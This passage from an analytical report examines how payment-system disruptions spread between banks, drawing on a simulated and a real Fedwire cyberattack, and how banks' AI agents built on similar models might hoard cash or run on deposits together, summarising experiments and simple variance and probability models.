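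The attack would have done more damage because frightened investors trade more, and each trade requires a payment. The top five banks' daily payments rose from about four times their reserves to almost six times. Their share of all payments rose by about 3 percentage points, so the system depended on them more than usual. Banks also began to pay later in the day, which suggests they were already holding on to cash.

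Hoarding greatly increased the difference between calm and stressed markets. With hoarding, the value of unsent payments in March was nearly three times its level in other months. The trigger for hoarding was each bank's largest deficit in all of 2020, including March, so it was not set artificially low for a turbulent month.

Vulnerability then fell steeply from the second week of March, as the Federal Reserve bought assets and lent heavily to calm the markets. By April, the top five banks' payments were only about twice their reserves. The extra reserves would have helped banks cope with missing payments, although the Federal Reserve was not trying to protect them from cyberattacks.

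### A real attack on a shared provider

Kotidis and Schreft (2025), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, studied a multi-day cyberattack on a company that provided core services to banks. When the company discovered the attack, it took its computers offline to limit the damage, which cut its customers off from their usual way of sending Fedwire payments. The company's name and the dates are confidential. More than 50 institutions were affected, and the average one was larger than 90 per cent of American banks. None of the country's very largest banks used the company to send Fedwire payments.

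The 2023 version of the paper explains how the researchers isolated the effect of the attack. They measured how much each bank's payments to each recipient had changed from the same weekday a week earlier, then compared this change between the provider's customers and other banks that paid the same recipient on the same day. Market news or a busy settlement day would affect both groups, so the difference between them should be due to the attack.

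| Period | Fall in number of payments | Fall in value of payments |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 33% | 46% |
| Middle days (average) | 13% | 20% |
| Last day | 11% | 18% |

Payments recovered partly because customers found other ways to send them. Fedwire accepts payments through a website or, for a few transactions at a time, over the telephone. Staff need advance authorisation and have to prove who they are, so switching to these methods was slow. On the first day, 74 per cent of customers managed to send at least one payment, compared with 93 per cent on a normal day. More than 6 per cent sent nothing until the attack was over. Customers could not realistically switch to a rival provider because the providers' systems were expensive and incompatible.

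Customers also sent their largest payments first once they were running late, as A's staff do in the last row of the opening table. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening at customers' request. Without the evening payments, payment value would have fallen by 51 per cent on the first day instead of 46.

The improvement on the last day came mainly from the provider's repairs rather than from banks getting better at working without it. By then, the provider had probably restored service to 38 per cent of its customers. Among those still waiting, payments were down 46 per cent by value, as much as on the first day.

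### How much the contingency plans helped

Kotidis and Schreft conclude that the contingency plans of the banks and the provider reduced the effect by more than half. The 2023 version bases this on the first day. The provider's customers normally sent 0.7 per cent of the value of all Fedwire payments, so the total would have fallen by 0.7 per cent if they had sent nothing. Their payments fell by an estimated 46 per cent, which reduced the total by only 0.32 per cent.

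The estimate that the plans saved more than half of customers' payments may be too favourable. It relies on a 46 per cent fall, which is an average over pairs of banks. The total value of customers' payments fell by 72 per cent compared with the same day a week earlier. The two figures probably differ because a small payment relationship can count as much as a large one in the average. If we use the total, about 0.5 per cent of Fedwire payments went missing. The plans clearly helped, but by this measure they saved less than a third of what customers would normally have sent.

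It is also unclear whether a bank's size helped it keep paying. The 2023 version found almost no effect, while the published paper reports that large banks performed better.

### How far the disruption spread

Banks that didn't use the provider could still be hurt if the provider's customers normally paid them. About 60 per cent of receiving banks were in this position, and on average they got 15 per cent of their incoming payments from those customers. On the first day, each percentage point of this exposure was associated with a fall of about 0.7 per cent in incoming payments. A bank with average exposure would therefore have received roughly 10 per cent less than usual, about what we would expect if the customers' payments fell by 72 per cent.

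These banks had several ways to replace the missing money:

- Smaller banks, especially those with low reserves, were more likely to borrow from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility.
- Many larger banks borrowed in the market where banks lend to one another overnight.
- The largest banks with ample reserves simply used them.

Most small banks remained unlikely to borrow from the Federal Reserve. Even for those with low reserves, exposure of 15 per cent raised the chance of borrowing on the first day by only about 0.6 percentage points. But banks did borrow or run down reserves, which suggests that the shortage was real.

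During normal business hours on the first day, these banks paid less themselves and passed the problem on. Each percentage point of exposure was associated with a fall of roughly 0.2 per cent in the payments they sent. They caught up somewhat in the evening, and with those payments included, the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Kotidis and Schreft conclude that the disruption stopped with these banks, but the estimated fall was about the same size with or without the evening payments. From the second day on, there was no significant fall, so it would be safer to say that any further effect was small and brief.

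### Why the two studies point in different directions

The real attack does not prove that the simulation was too pessimistic, because the simulated shock was much larger. Each of the top five banks sends about a tenth of all Fedwire payments on average, some 14 times as much as all the provider's affected customers combined. Banks that replaced a modest shortfall from a group of mid-sized payers might not be able to replace a much larger one from a top-five bank.

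In the simulation, banks that react can only stop paying, whereas during the real attack staff used the telephone, borrowed money and worked late. Kotidis and Schreft criticise earlier simulations for leaving out contingency plans and for finding contagion that depends on their assumptions about how banks react. This criticism applies mainly to the hoarding results. The published simulation's estimate that 31 per cent of the network would be impaired doesn't depend on panic, because it assumes that other banks carry on as normal.

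Reserves affect the results in both studies. In 2018, American banks held about $1.8 trillion to $2.3 trillion at the Federal Reserve, far more than before the financial crisis. In the real attack, the banks with the most reserves used them to keep paying instead of hoarding them. The simulation rules out this response because its trigger does not depend on how much money a bank has left.

The central bank helped in the real attack by lending and extending hours, and the simulation includes neither. The central bank could probably lend enough to cover a one-day failure at a large bank, but a longer one would be harder to cover. *When It Rains, It Pours* warns that the amounts needed could exceed what banks can borrow against their available collateral. It proposes an emergency processor that could send payments on behalf of the affected bank, so that other banks would have a smaller shortage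 to cover.

The real attack is better evidence of how banks respond to a manageable problem, while the simulation is more useful for judging how large a problem they could face. Neither study shows when banks would stop supporting the system and start protecting themselves. The 2020 results suggest that they would do so sooner when markets are under stress, but no real attack has yet tested this.

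### When customers withdraw their money

Both studies follow payments between banks and leave out runs by customers. *Cyber runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019) examines how wholesale depositors, the companies and funds that keep very large sums at a bank, might react to a cyberattack on it. They might withdraw their money from that bank and from others they feared could be next.

Twelve of the most important American financial institutions had enough liquid assets to survive a fairly extreme run of this kind, and they could also borrow from the Federal Reserve. But even if the banks survive, investment funds and other firms may hold back payments they would normally send if they don't know which banks are safe to use. Duffie and Younger suggest an emergency bank that would only process payments between important nonbank firms while the usual routes were in doubt.

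If an outage stops a bank from sending payments, customers of the affected service have less reason to run, because none of them can get their money out first. Eisenbach and colleagues point out, however, that uncertainty could still cause a run on parts of the bank that are working normally. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. The IMF's *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* (2024) found no significant cyber runs, only modest and somewhat persistent withdrawals from smaller American banks after attacks.

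### Applying the results to a shared AI provider

The right comparison for an AI provider's failure depends first on who its customers are. The real attack is a reasonable guide if they are mid-sized banks that send a small share of payments, but the outcome could be far worse if they include several of the largest banks. Eisenbach and colleagues simulated the failure of a data and systems provider with some large and medium-sized customers, assuming that none of them could send payments. The failure impaired about 60 per cent of the banking system by assets, even without hoarding. That figure appears to include the provider's own customers, so not all of it is contagion.

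An analyst also has to ask what would replace the AI if it failed. The banks in the real attack could use backup channels that the Federal Reserve already offered, but about a quarter of customers still sent nothing on the first day. If an AI system that screens payments for fraud goes down, the bank can still reach Fedwire, but it needs people to check the payments or permission to send them unchecked.

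The opening table can serve as a template for such an analysis, and the calculation is worth repeating for a day of heavy trading. An accidental outage is less likely than a deliberate attack to come at the worst moment, but it could by chance.

Neither study covers a case in which several banks receive the same wrong output. Fedwire payments are final, so a bank that acted on such an output might have to recover money it had already sent. Extra reserves would help it make its other payments in the meantime, but wouldn't help it identify which payments were wrong.

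Both studies also describe people deciding how to respond. A rule that stops all payments once a deficit passes a record level seems too crude to describe a bank's treasury staff, but it could accurately describe an automated agent whose owner told it to follow that rule. To know whether the real attack is a good guide to a future one, we would need to know whether the agents can borrow, set priorities and ask for more time as the staff did, and whether anyone would be available to overrule them.

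## When the participants run on the same AI model

During the attack on the Fedwire provider, each bank's staff found their own way to keep making payments, and some took much longer than others. AI agents may differ less. If the agents that manage cash at A, B and C run on similar models, the same alarming news could lead them to change strategy in similar ways within a minute, even if the three banks owed one another nothing.

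*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, distinguishes contagion from "algorithmic coupling", in which decisions move together because the banks use similar AI. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) also lists cascading failures separately from "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share weaknesses.

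Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

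### How it differs from a cascade

| | Cascade | Correlated strategy change |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | One participant's loss or missed payment harms the next | Similar models reach the same decision from the same information |
| Speed | At least one step for each link | As fast as the agents read the news |
| Trace in the data | Trouble follows recorded links, in order | Many participants switch at once, linked or not |
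| Remedy | Smaller exposures, more capital, rescue of the first to fail | Different response rules, staggered timing, human approval of large changes |

A rescue can stop a cascade by preventing the first failure. If all three agents hoard because of the same news story, there is no first failure to prevent, though their hoarding can still start a cascade.

Contagion and a shared response to the same news can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) warns that total losses look much the same whether participants share a hidden cause, pass trouble to one another or copy one another. Time-stamped records of each bank's payments would help, but a cascade among agents that react within seconds might also look simultaneous. A clearer test is to show an agent the news but not what other banks are doing. If it still stops paying, it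 doesn't need a link to those banks to join in.

Agreement between agents in calm markets is also an unreliable warning sign. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) points out that two agents may make similar forecasts for temporary reasons, such as similar recent experience. Agents that encode the state of the market in the same way are more worrying, because they tend to be alike in which signals they emphasise and which they miss, especially in a crisis.

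### Why adding agents does not average out the risk

Suppose *N* agents each decide how much to sell, and each agent's decision has a variance of σ². If the decisions are independent, unusually large and small sales mostly cancel out. If every pair of agents has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average decision is

σ²[(1 − ρ)/*N* + ρ].

To get this result, we add up *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divide by *N*². As the number of agents grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches ρσ², so the variance of the average never falls below ρσ².

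We can also express this as the number of independent agents whose average would vary just as much:

effective number = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, ten to 1.8, and 1,000 to 2.0. Correlations this high are plausible for real AI models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

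Agreement is not harmful in itself. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the variance formula only to the part of a trader's behaviour that does not push prices towards their true value. In the paper's simulated market, AI traders kept prices closer to true value when their information was accurate, but drove prices away from it when they all read the same false commentary.

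Using models from different developers removes only part of the correlation. Ross and colleagues separate the variation that agents share from belonging to one model family from the variation that all agents share, for example by reading the same news or holding similar portfolios. Suppose the model family accounts for 30 per cent of the variance and the factors common to all agents account for 20 per cent. Two agents from the same family then have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.2. Even if every agent came from a different family, the effective number of independent agents could not exceed five.

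### The chance that every bank hoards

The effective number describes how much the average varies, but a complete freeze requires every bank to hoard at once. Suppose each of the three banks' agents hoards with probability 0.1 on a day of bad news.

| How the agents decide | Chance that all three hoard | Chance that at least one hoards |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.001 | 0.27 |
| Together on half of such days, independently on the rest | 0.05 | 0.19 |
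| Always together | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The debts, cash reserves and each agent's own behaviour are the same in every row. A supervisor who tested the agents one at a time would find that each hoards 10 per cent of the time, but could not tell which row applied. When the agents always switch together, hoarding happens on fewer days, but a complete freeze is 100 times as likely as when they decide independently. With ten banks, the chance of a freeze would be one in ten billion if they decided independently and one in ten if they always switched together.

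If the agents switch together on only one bad day in ten, the chance of a freeze is about 0.011, or 11 times the figure for independent decisions. The average amount settled changes much less. With the amounts from the earlier gridlock example, about 88 of the 90 due would settle on an average bad day if the banks decided independently, and 81 if they always switched together.

In the half-and-half case, each pair of banks has a correlation of 0.5, but that alone doesn't determine the chance of a freeze. With the same correlation, the chance could be as low as 0.01 if the banks tended to hoard in pairs, or as high as 0.055. Counting how often all the agents switch in tests is therefore safer than estimating the chance from pairwise correlations.

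### Shared faults, contagion and deference

Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve staff writing in a personal capacity, model the average harm caused by a large group of agents. Their model combines a shock that hits every agent, contagion between agents, and a tendency to follow one another.

The common shock is a fault in a model that all the agents use. In one illustration, each agent's own mistakes cause harm of 0.15 on average, and a shared fault adds 1 to every agent's harm in 3 per cent of cases. Nagaraj and Lee look at the worst 5 per cent of cases. In a very large group, individual mistakes average out, but the shared fault is present in three fifths of those worst cases. Average harm in them is therefore 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75, compared with 0.18 over all cases. In symbols, the floor is

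μ + *Mp*/*t*,

where μ is the average harm from individual mistakes, *M* is the extra harm from a shared fault, *p* is its probability, and *t* is the share of worst cases considered, which must be at least *p*. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula.

Contagion spreads through technical links, such as shared tools or passwords. If each agent has *c* links on average and each link transmits a fault with probability *q*, the outcome depends on β = *cq*, the average number of agents each affected agent infects. Outbreaks stay small when β is below one, but above one an outbreak can reach a share *S* of all agents, given by *S* = 1 − e^(−β*S*). With β = 2, this is about 80 per cent. Dividing the agents into four equal, isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to about 20 per cent of all agents.

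A compromised agent can also send messages that persuade other agents to act. If technical links contribute 0.8 to β and messages contribute 0.4, neither could sustain a large outbreak alone, but together they could spread an outbreak to 31 per cent of the agents. This assumes that an agent persuaded by a message can then spread the problem by both routes. A map of software dependencies would not show the message routes, so the analyst also needs to record which agents can message which others.

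Deference means an agent's behaviour depends on what the others do. In the model, each agent adds a fraction λ of the other agents' average harm to its own. This multiplies the group's average harm by 1/(1 − λ), so a λ of 0.5 doubles it. If λ is constant, deference magnifies a common shock but doesn't create one.

The result is more troubling if agents defer to one another more under stress. Suppose every agent runs on a different model and they share no fault, but λ rises from 0.1 in normal conditions to 0.6 under stress, which occurs in 3 per cent of cases. Average harm is then 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17, in normal conditions and 0.15/0.4, or 0.375, under stress. Over the worst 5 per cent of cases it is 0.29. Adding agents doesn't lower this figure, even though they run on different models, because they all become more deferential at the same time.

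Nagaraj and Lee suggest designing agents that do not become more deferential under stress, or separating them into groups that face different conditions. In their example, the excess over average harm is 0.12 with one group, 0.023 with 16 groups and still 0.011 with 64. Separation would help even less in a market-wide crisis, which reaches every group. They acknowledge that rising deference is a conjecture, because no experiment had yet tested whether AI agents copy one another more under stress.

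### AI advisers that sell together

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) attributes the danger less to the AI models than to the rules that determine when agents sell. Kohli simulates AI agents that manage savings for private clients. In the baseline, they hold 5 per cent of a market of 20 large American shares. The underlying returns come from real data for 1990–2022, reshuffled in blocks, and the agents' trades move prices further.

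Each agent forms views about which shares to favour and updates them when its client starts a conversation, which happens more often after large market moves. It also checks its client's risk every day. Half of the agents have a rule that cuts their shareholdings when the market becomes more volatile, and 30 per cent have a rule that halves their shareholdings after a 15 per cent loss. Agents sell as soon as they decide to.

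Kohli calculates the effective number of independent views among a very large number of clients as

1/[(1 − *h*)(*r* + (1 − *r*)*H*)].

Here *H* is the chance that two random clients use the same provider, *r* is the share of variation in models' views common to all providers, and *h* is the share of variation in agents' views due to clients' personal circumstances. One chatbot had 80.5 per cent of worldwide usage in September 2026, which makes *H* 0.66. With *r* at 0.48 and *h* at 0.4, the effective number is about 2.0. Ten providers with equal shares would raise it to 3.1, and it could not exceed 3.5 however many providers there were.

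In the simulation, having ten equal providers made no measurable difference to selling in a crisis, although we might have expected it to reduce selling at least somewhat. An agent that likes one share buys it and sells another, so agents with similar views crowd into the same shares without much net selling of the whole market. Market-wide selling comes mostly from the risk rules, which respond to the same volatility and falling prices whichever model the agent uses.

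A comparison with slower automation supports this explanation. Kohli gave the same views to a traditional automated adviser that reviews each client monthly, on staggered days. The AI agents caused about 1.5 to 1.9 times as much tail selling. Kohli measures tail selling as the five-day price fall, caused by the agents' own trades, that is exceeded in only 1 per cent of five-day periods. At a market share of 5 per cent, this fall was about 1.4 per cent.

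The changes that worked best altered the timing and settings of the automation.

| Change | Effect on tail selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% |
| Much more personalised views | +6% |
| Large random variations in each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A limit on agents' daily trading when it is unusually heavy | −35% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | −52% |
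| The last three changes together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients, whereas random variations in views cost them the equivalent of about 2.3 per cent a year because they led to far more trading. The limit on daily trading applied on 15 per cent of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1 per cent in the combination, because the other two changes had already prevented most of the rush.

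The best change depends on the risk rule. Giving agents different settings reduced tail selling by 65 per cent when every agent responded to volatility. When every agent responded to losses, different settings had no clear effect, but spreading trades over five days reduced tail selling by 34 per cent.

The danger from AI agents is greatest in fast crashes. Kohli also replayed past crises with these agents holding 10 per cent of the market. The agents deepened the fall of early 2020 by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 when the three changes were in place. In the slower crisis of 2008, they made the final fall slightly smaller because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached the bottom.

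Common warning signs would miss much of this. Even when agents held 15 per cent of the market, its yearly volatility was 19.7 per cent, compared with 19.5 per cent without them. Across 240 simulated markets, the concentration of providers did not predict later tail selling. An index based on the agents' combined trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56 per cent of the variation.

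### Does it help to use different models?

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should act before a crisis to limit dependence on any single model. Kohli replies that prevention should target synchronised rules as well as model choice.

Kohli's simulation and Nagaraj and Lee's model disagree less when the problem is a fault at one provider. Kohli simulated a false, pessimistic signal that reached only one provider's clients. Prices fell by about 1.05 per cent when that provider had 80 per cent of clients, 0.67 per cent when it had 40 per cent, and 0.19 per cent when it had 10 per cent. Having more providers therefore limits the damage from such a fault, as Nagaraj and Lee's model would suggest. But when the signal reached every provider, prices fell by about 1.2 per cent whether the market had one dominant provider or ten equal ones.

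The real disagreement is about market-wide stress when no provider has failed, and Kohli's result on this partly follows from the simulation's design. The provider affects an agent's views about shares but not its risk rule, so changing the provider can't change when the rule makes the agent sell. If the AI model decided when to cut risk, the choice of model could matter much more.

In the three-bank example, suppose each bank's agent hoards when an index of market stress passes a set level. If all three use a level that the index passes on 10 per cent of bad-news days, payments freeze on 10 per cent of those days, even if three different companies built the agents. Now suppose the banks all use the same model but choose levels that the index passes on 5, 10 and 15 per cent of bad-news days. The average bank hoards as often as before, but payments freeze on only 5 per cent of those days.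 Bank A should have the 5 per cent level, because all 90 can settle as long as A spends its reserves.

This solution requires a setting that the banks can vary. If each agent instead reads the news and decides for itself, its owner may not know what would make it hoard. The banks could then give their agents different instructions or use different models, but they would have to test whether either change made the agents behave differently.

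Nagaraj and Lee's case for limiting shared models is strongest if different models fail independently, but Ross and colleagues found that capable models from different companies also behave alike. The deference result weakens the case further, because it leaves a common risk even when no two agents share a model. On balance, using several providers is worthwhile because it protects against a fault at one of them, but it is a poor substitute for checking when the agents would act.

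Neither model is a forecast. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their numbers as illustrative. Kohli bases some inputs on data, such as providers' market shares and how similar the models' views are, but assumes others, including how much of the market agents manage and how many follow each risk rule. The simulated agents follow fixed formulas and are not language models. Other investors appear only through the price formula, so no one decides to buy when shares look cheap. The reduction from the three changes stayed between 59 and 70 per cent under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, but none of these let agents abandon their rules in a crisis.

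It may also be hard to diversify later. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models human skill as declining when firms rely on AI, so in that model a market that depends on similar AI systems can't return to human judgement just by cutting its AI use back to the level at which the dependence began.

This loss of skill also matters for emergency controls. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank to study whether AI agents herd. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, a Chinese news report, possible safeguards include circuit breakers and kill switches that would limit or halt trading. A halt can stop agents from selling. But if the agents are holding back payments, switching them off doesn't send the money, so the banks would still need staff who know how to make the payments.

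## Measuring how alike AI agents respond under stress

The earlier freeze calculations assumed that each bank's agent hoards on 10 per cent of bad-news days, and that the agents switch together on some share of those days. To replace these assumptions with measurements, a modeller needs to know how readily an agent protects itself, how it reacts when others do so, and how often several agents make the same choice from the same information. Researchers have begun to measure all three with large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and most AI agents, though rarely in the same experiment.

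### One agent managing a bank's cash

Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, asked OpenAI's o3 model to act as a bank's cash manager. It had $10 to spend and two payments of $1 waiting, and an urgent payment of $10 might arrive in the next period. The model held back both small payments in all ten runs, whether the chance of the urgent payment was 50 per cent or 0.5 per cent. It gave a different answer in one run when the chance was 0.25 per cent, and in three runs when it was 0.1 per cent.

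This is extremely cautious. Holding back delays $2 for certain, while sending the money risks delaying an urgent $10. At a probability of 0.5 per cent, holding back makes sense only if delaying an urgent dollar costs more than 40 times as much as delaying an ordinary one. The prompt gave no costs, so the model had to supply its own. Its behaviour is close to the rule "hold back small payments whenever an urgent one is possible".

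Harder problems produced a little more variety. When the model had payments of $1 and $2 waiting and a 90 per cent chance of receiving $2, it sent the $1 and held the $2 in nine runs out of ten. When it had to decide how much cash to set aside for three periods, it chose $5 in eight runs out of ten. The other answers were all more cautious. Ten runs are too few to measure rare behaviour, since an agent that gives the same answer ten times could still answer differently up to a quarter of the time.

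If A, B and C all used this agent and each thought an urgent payment might arrive, all three would probably hold back small payments, even though none had lost money. The experiment can't show whether they would start paying again once others did, because it represents the other banks only as a stated probability. *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems* (Danisman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has since examined the case of several agents.

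Aldasoro and Desai also had an agent fill in a questionnaire about unusual payments, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sends $1 million to $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human help. That is sensible for one bank on an ordinary day, but in a crisis many payments look unusual, and staff at every bank could receive a flood of requests at once.

### Depositors that run

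Experiments on bank runs do let agents affect one another. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, built a simulation called FRAIL, in which 15 AI depositors hold a total of 15 units in a bank. The bank has about 1.1 units in cash and 15.1 in long-term assets, which it can sell early for 85 per cent of their recorded value. A depositor who withdraws gets back 1 for each unit deposited, and one who stays to the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank becomes insolvent once withdrawals exceed 8.48 units.

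The game lasts 12 rounds. In each round, every depositor sees the bank's cash, its assets and the share of deposits withdrawn in the previous round, then reports a probability of withdrawing. The depositors can't communicate. The bank failed in 77 per cent of episodes.

In a second game, eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets pay out later. The borrower defaulted in 83 per cent of episodes. Fu and colleagues tested seven models in September 2026, running each model through five episodes of each version of each game.

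| Model | Bank survives | Bank survives when depositors can form a coalition | Borrower survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

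A modeller can't label an AI model calm or nervous, because its behaviour can depend on its role. DeepSeek agents never brought down the bank when they acted as depositors, but always brought down the borrower when they acted as lenders. With only five episodes, even a bank that failed every time could have a true survival rate of up to 43 per cent.

Running was not necessarily a mistake. If the bank fails just after passing its limit, depositors who stayed get about 0.84 per unit. A depositor choosing between leaving now and staying to the end should therefore stay only if the bank is more than about 59 per cent likely to survive. GPT depositors who expected the others to run were right to leave, and DeepSeek depositors who expected the others to stay were right to stay. In both cases, the depositors' beliefs helped produce the outcome they expected, as in the payment game between human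 bankers.

The simulation makes failure more likely by drawing again in every round, so even a low reported chance of withdrawing adds up. If all the depositors reported 10 per cent every time, about 72 per cent of them would leave within 12 rounds and the bank would fail. Even 7 per cent would be enough, on average, to cause a failure. Most depositors reported higher probabilities than this, with the average rising towards 53 per cent, but repeated draws may have affected the models whose results were mixed. Fu and colleagues suggest checking this in future with a version in which depositors choose an action outright.

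The bank-run prompt also includes a reminder that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk", but none that everyone gains if everyone stays. In the lending game, the borrower has so little cash that it becomes insolvent, by a small margin, if both lenders due in the first round ask for their money. The 83 per cent figure therefore reflects the choices of the first two lenders as much as a general rush. Of the 29 defaults, 26 happened before the borrower's first assets paid out.

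But the results don't depend entirely on the bank being weak. In another version, Fu and colleagues gave the bank more cash and better assets, so that it could lose about 11.5 of its 15 in deposits without failing. With four of the models, it still survived only 3 of 20 episodes, compared with 1 of 20 before. These depositors seem to have responded more to the danger of a run than to how much the bank could withstand.

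### Promises to stay

Letting depositors form a coalition cut bank failures from 77 to 26 per cent. Members promised to stay and could leave only after giving three rounds' notice. When the bank instead asked depositors to sign an unpaid agreement to stay, 29 per cent of banks failed, one more failure in 35 episodes than with the coalition. Paying depositors to stay was less effective. 46 per cent of banks failed, partly because the promised payments added to their debts. In the lending game, the unpaid agreement worked best, with 37 per cent of borrowers defaulting.

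Part of this improvement is automatic, because the simulation enforces the promises and the bank can't become insolvent while about 6.5 of its deposits remain. Coalition members committed an average of 6.35 in the first round alone. But behaviour also changed. Depositors who had not joined reported only about a 20 per cent chance of withdrawing. One Claude depositor, offered the unpaid agreement, put its chance at 5 per cent and cited the amount others had already committed as a reason.

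To apply the coalition result to real agents, an analyst would have to identify the contract or rule that prevents them from leaving. An agent merely saying it will stay is a different mechanism, which these experiments did not test.

### Depositors who talk to one another

In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026), each AI depositor decides whether to withdraw and can write a post for others to read. The depositors differ in risk tolerance and in how much they trust the bank's figures compared with what other people say. The network connecting them reflects Twitter activity in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

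With the bank's finances held the same, runs were more likely and faster when its depositors had more connections to each other. Trouble spread between banks much more easily once the spillover rate, which measures how much information passes from one bank's depositors to another's, reached about 0.10. Overlap between the banks' depositors and the strength of the communication network also reinforced each other, so together they could have a large effect even when each had little effect alone.

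A modeller could use these results to decide which communication links to add to a map of debts. The figure of 0.10 depends on this simulation and how it measures spillovers, so it is not a safety limit for real banks. Rajan and Ruaño use the language model to stand in for human depositors, and they check its choices against a laboratory experiment with people. An agent instructed to protect its owner's money might behave differently.

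### Did sharing a model cause the runs?

Neither bank-run experiment can answer this question. In FRAIL, all the depositors in an episode use the same model, and no version mixes models or includes people. The coalition and the agreements change what depositors can promise and what they know, but not how similar they are. Rajan and Ruaño vary the connections between depositors, so they measure the effect of communication. Both experiments also give depositors the ordinary incentive to withdraw before others do, which could cause runs even among depositors who had nothing else in common.

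The FRAIL results show that the choice of model matters. For five of the seven models, the outcome for the bank was the same in all five episodes. The results compare the models with one another, but they don't show what would happen if depositors used several of them.

Suppose eight depositors used a model that always withdraws and seven used one that normally doesn't. With equal deposits, the bank could survive the eight withdrawals but not a ninth. Mixing models would save the bank if all seven kept their money in. But they might see the withdrawals and leave too, so the eight could cause the bank to fail even though the other seven would never have started a run.

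FRAIL may understate how suddenly identical agents could act. If 15 copies each report a 30 per cent chance of withdrawing, the simulation makes a separate random draw for each, so on average four or five ask for their money in that round. If the copies chose an action directly, all or none of them might ask at once. The separate draws remove some of the similarity that a study of shared models would need to measure.

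A better experiment would compare banks whose depositors all use the same model with banks whose depositors use different models. It would also show each model the same scripted withdrawal histories to measure how it reacts to a run it didn't cause. With those response curves, an analyst could simulate a varied group that is as cautious on average as a group of identical models. If the varied group ran on the bank as often, the incentive alone would be enough to explain the runs.

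### How often copies choose the same thing

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) use much simpler choices in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* to distinguish similarity from the effect of incentives. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. The researchers asked 16 models and 301 people to make choices such as naming a city, a colour or a month. In one condition, participants only had to give a valid answer. In the other two, they earned a reward for either matching an unseen partner's answer or giving a different one. Each model answered each of the 12 questions 50 times under each condition.

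| Chance that two give the same answer | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

The left-hand column shows how similar the answers are when there is no strategic reason to agree. The changes along each row show that models, like people, respond to incentives. Copies of the same model give matching answers much more often than people do, whether they are trying to match or trying to differ. Using different models removes most, but not all, of the unwanted agreement.

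Models varied widely around these averages. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93 per cent of the time even when they should have differed, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11 per cent of the time. The models' written reasoning often included the need to pick something obscure, but two copies that reason the same way can arrive at the same obscure answer.

A random choice would avoid this problem. If two banks each picked one of ten time slots at random to sell bonds, they would pick the same one only 10 per cent of the time. Language models are poor at choosing randomly, though they did better when Ballestero and colleagues told them to write a long list of answers first and then pick one at random. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also reduced agreement, but the models still did worse than people at making different choices. A bank could instead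 have ordinary software draw the time slot at random.

In the payment game, banks do better when they match, so copies might be good at settling on early payment, but they might equally all settle on waiting. A modeller can't infer which from the 72 per cent figure, and naming a city involves no money, deadline or fear of loss. These results are good evidence that copies are unusually similar, but they don't measure how often banks would hoard together.

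Forecasts are closer to the decisions a bank's agent has to make. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, by the earlier formula for the effective number of agents.

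The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters independently give an event a 30 per cent chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.7. Spiro compares the models with human correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but those come from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. A modeller should be wary of using 0.77 as the correlation between two agents' actions.

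### Traders who read the same news

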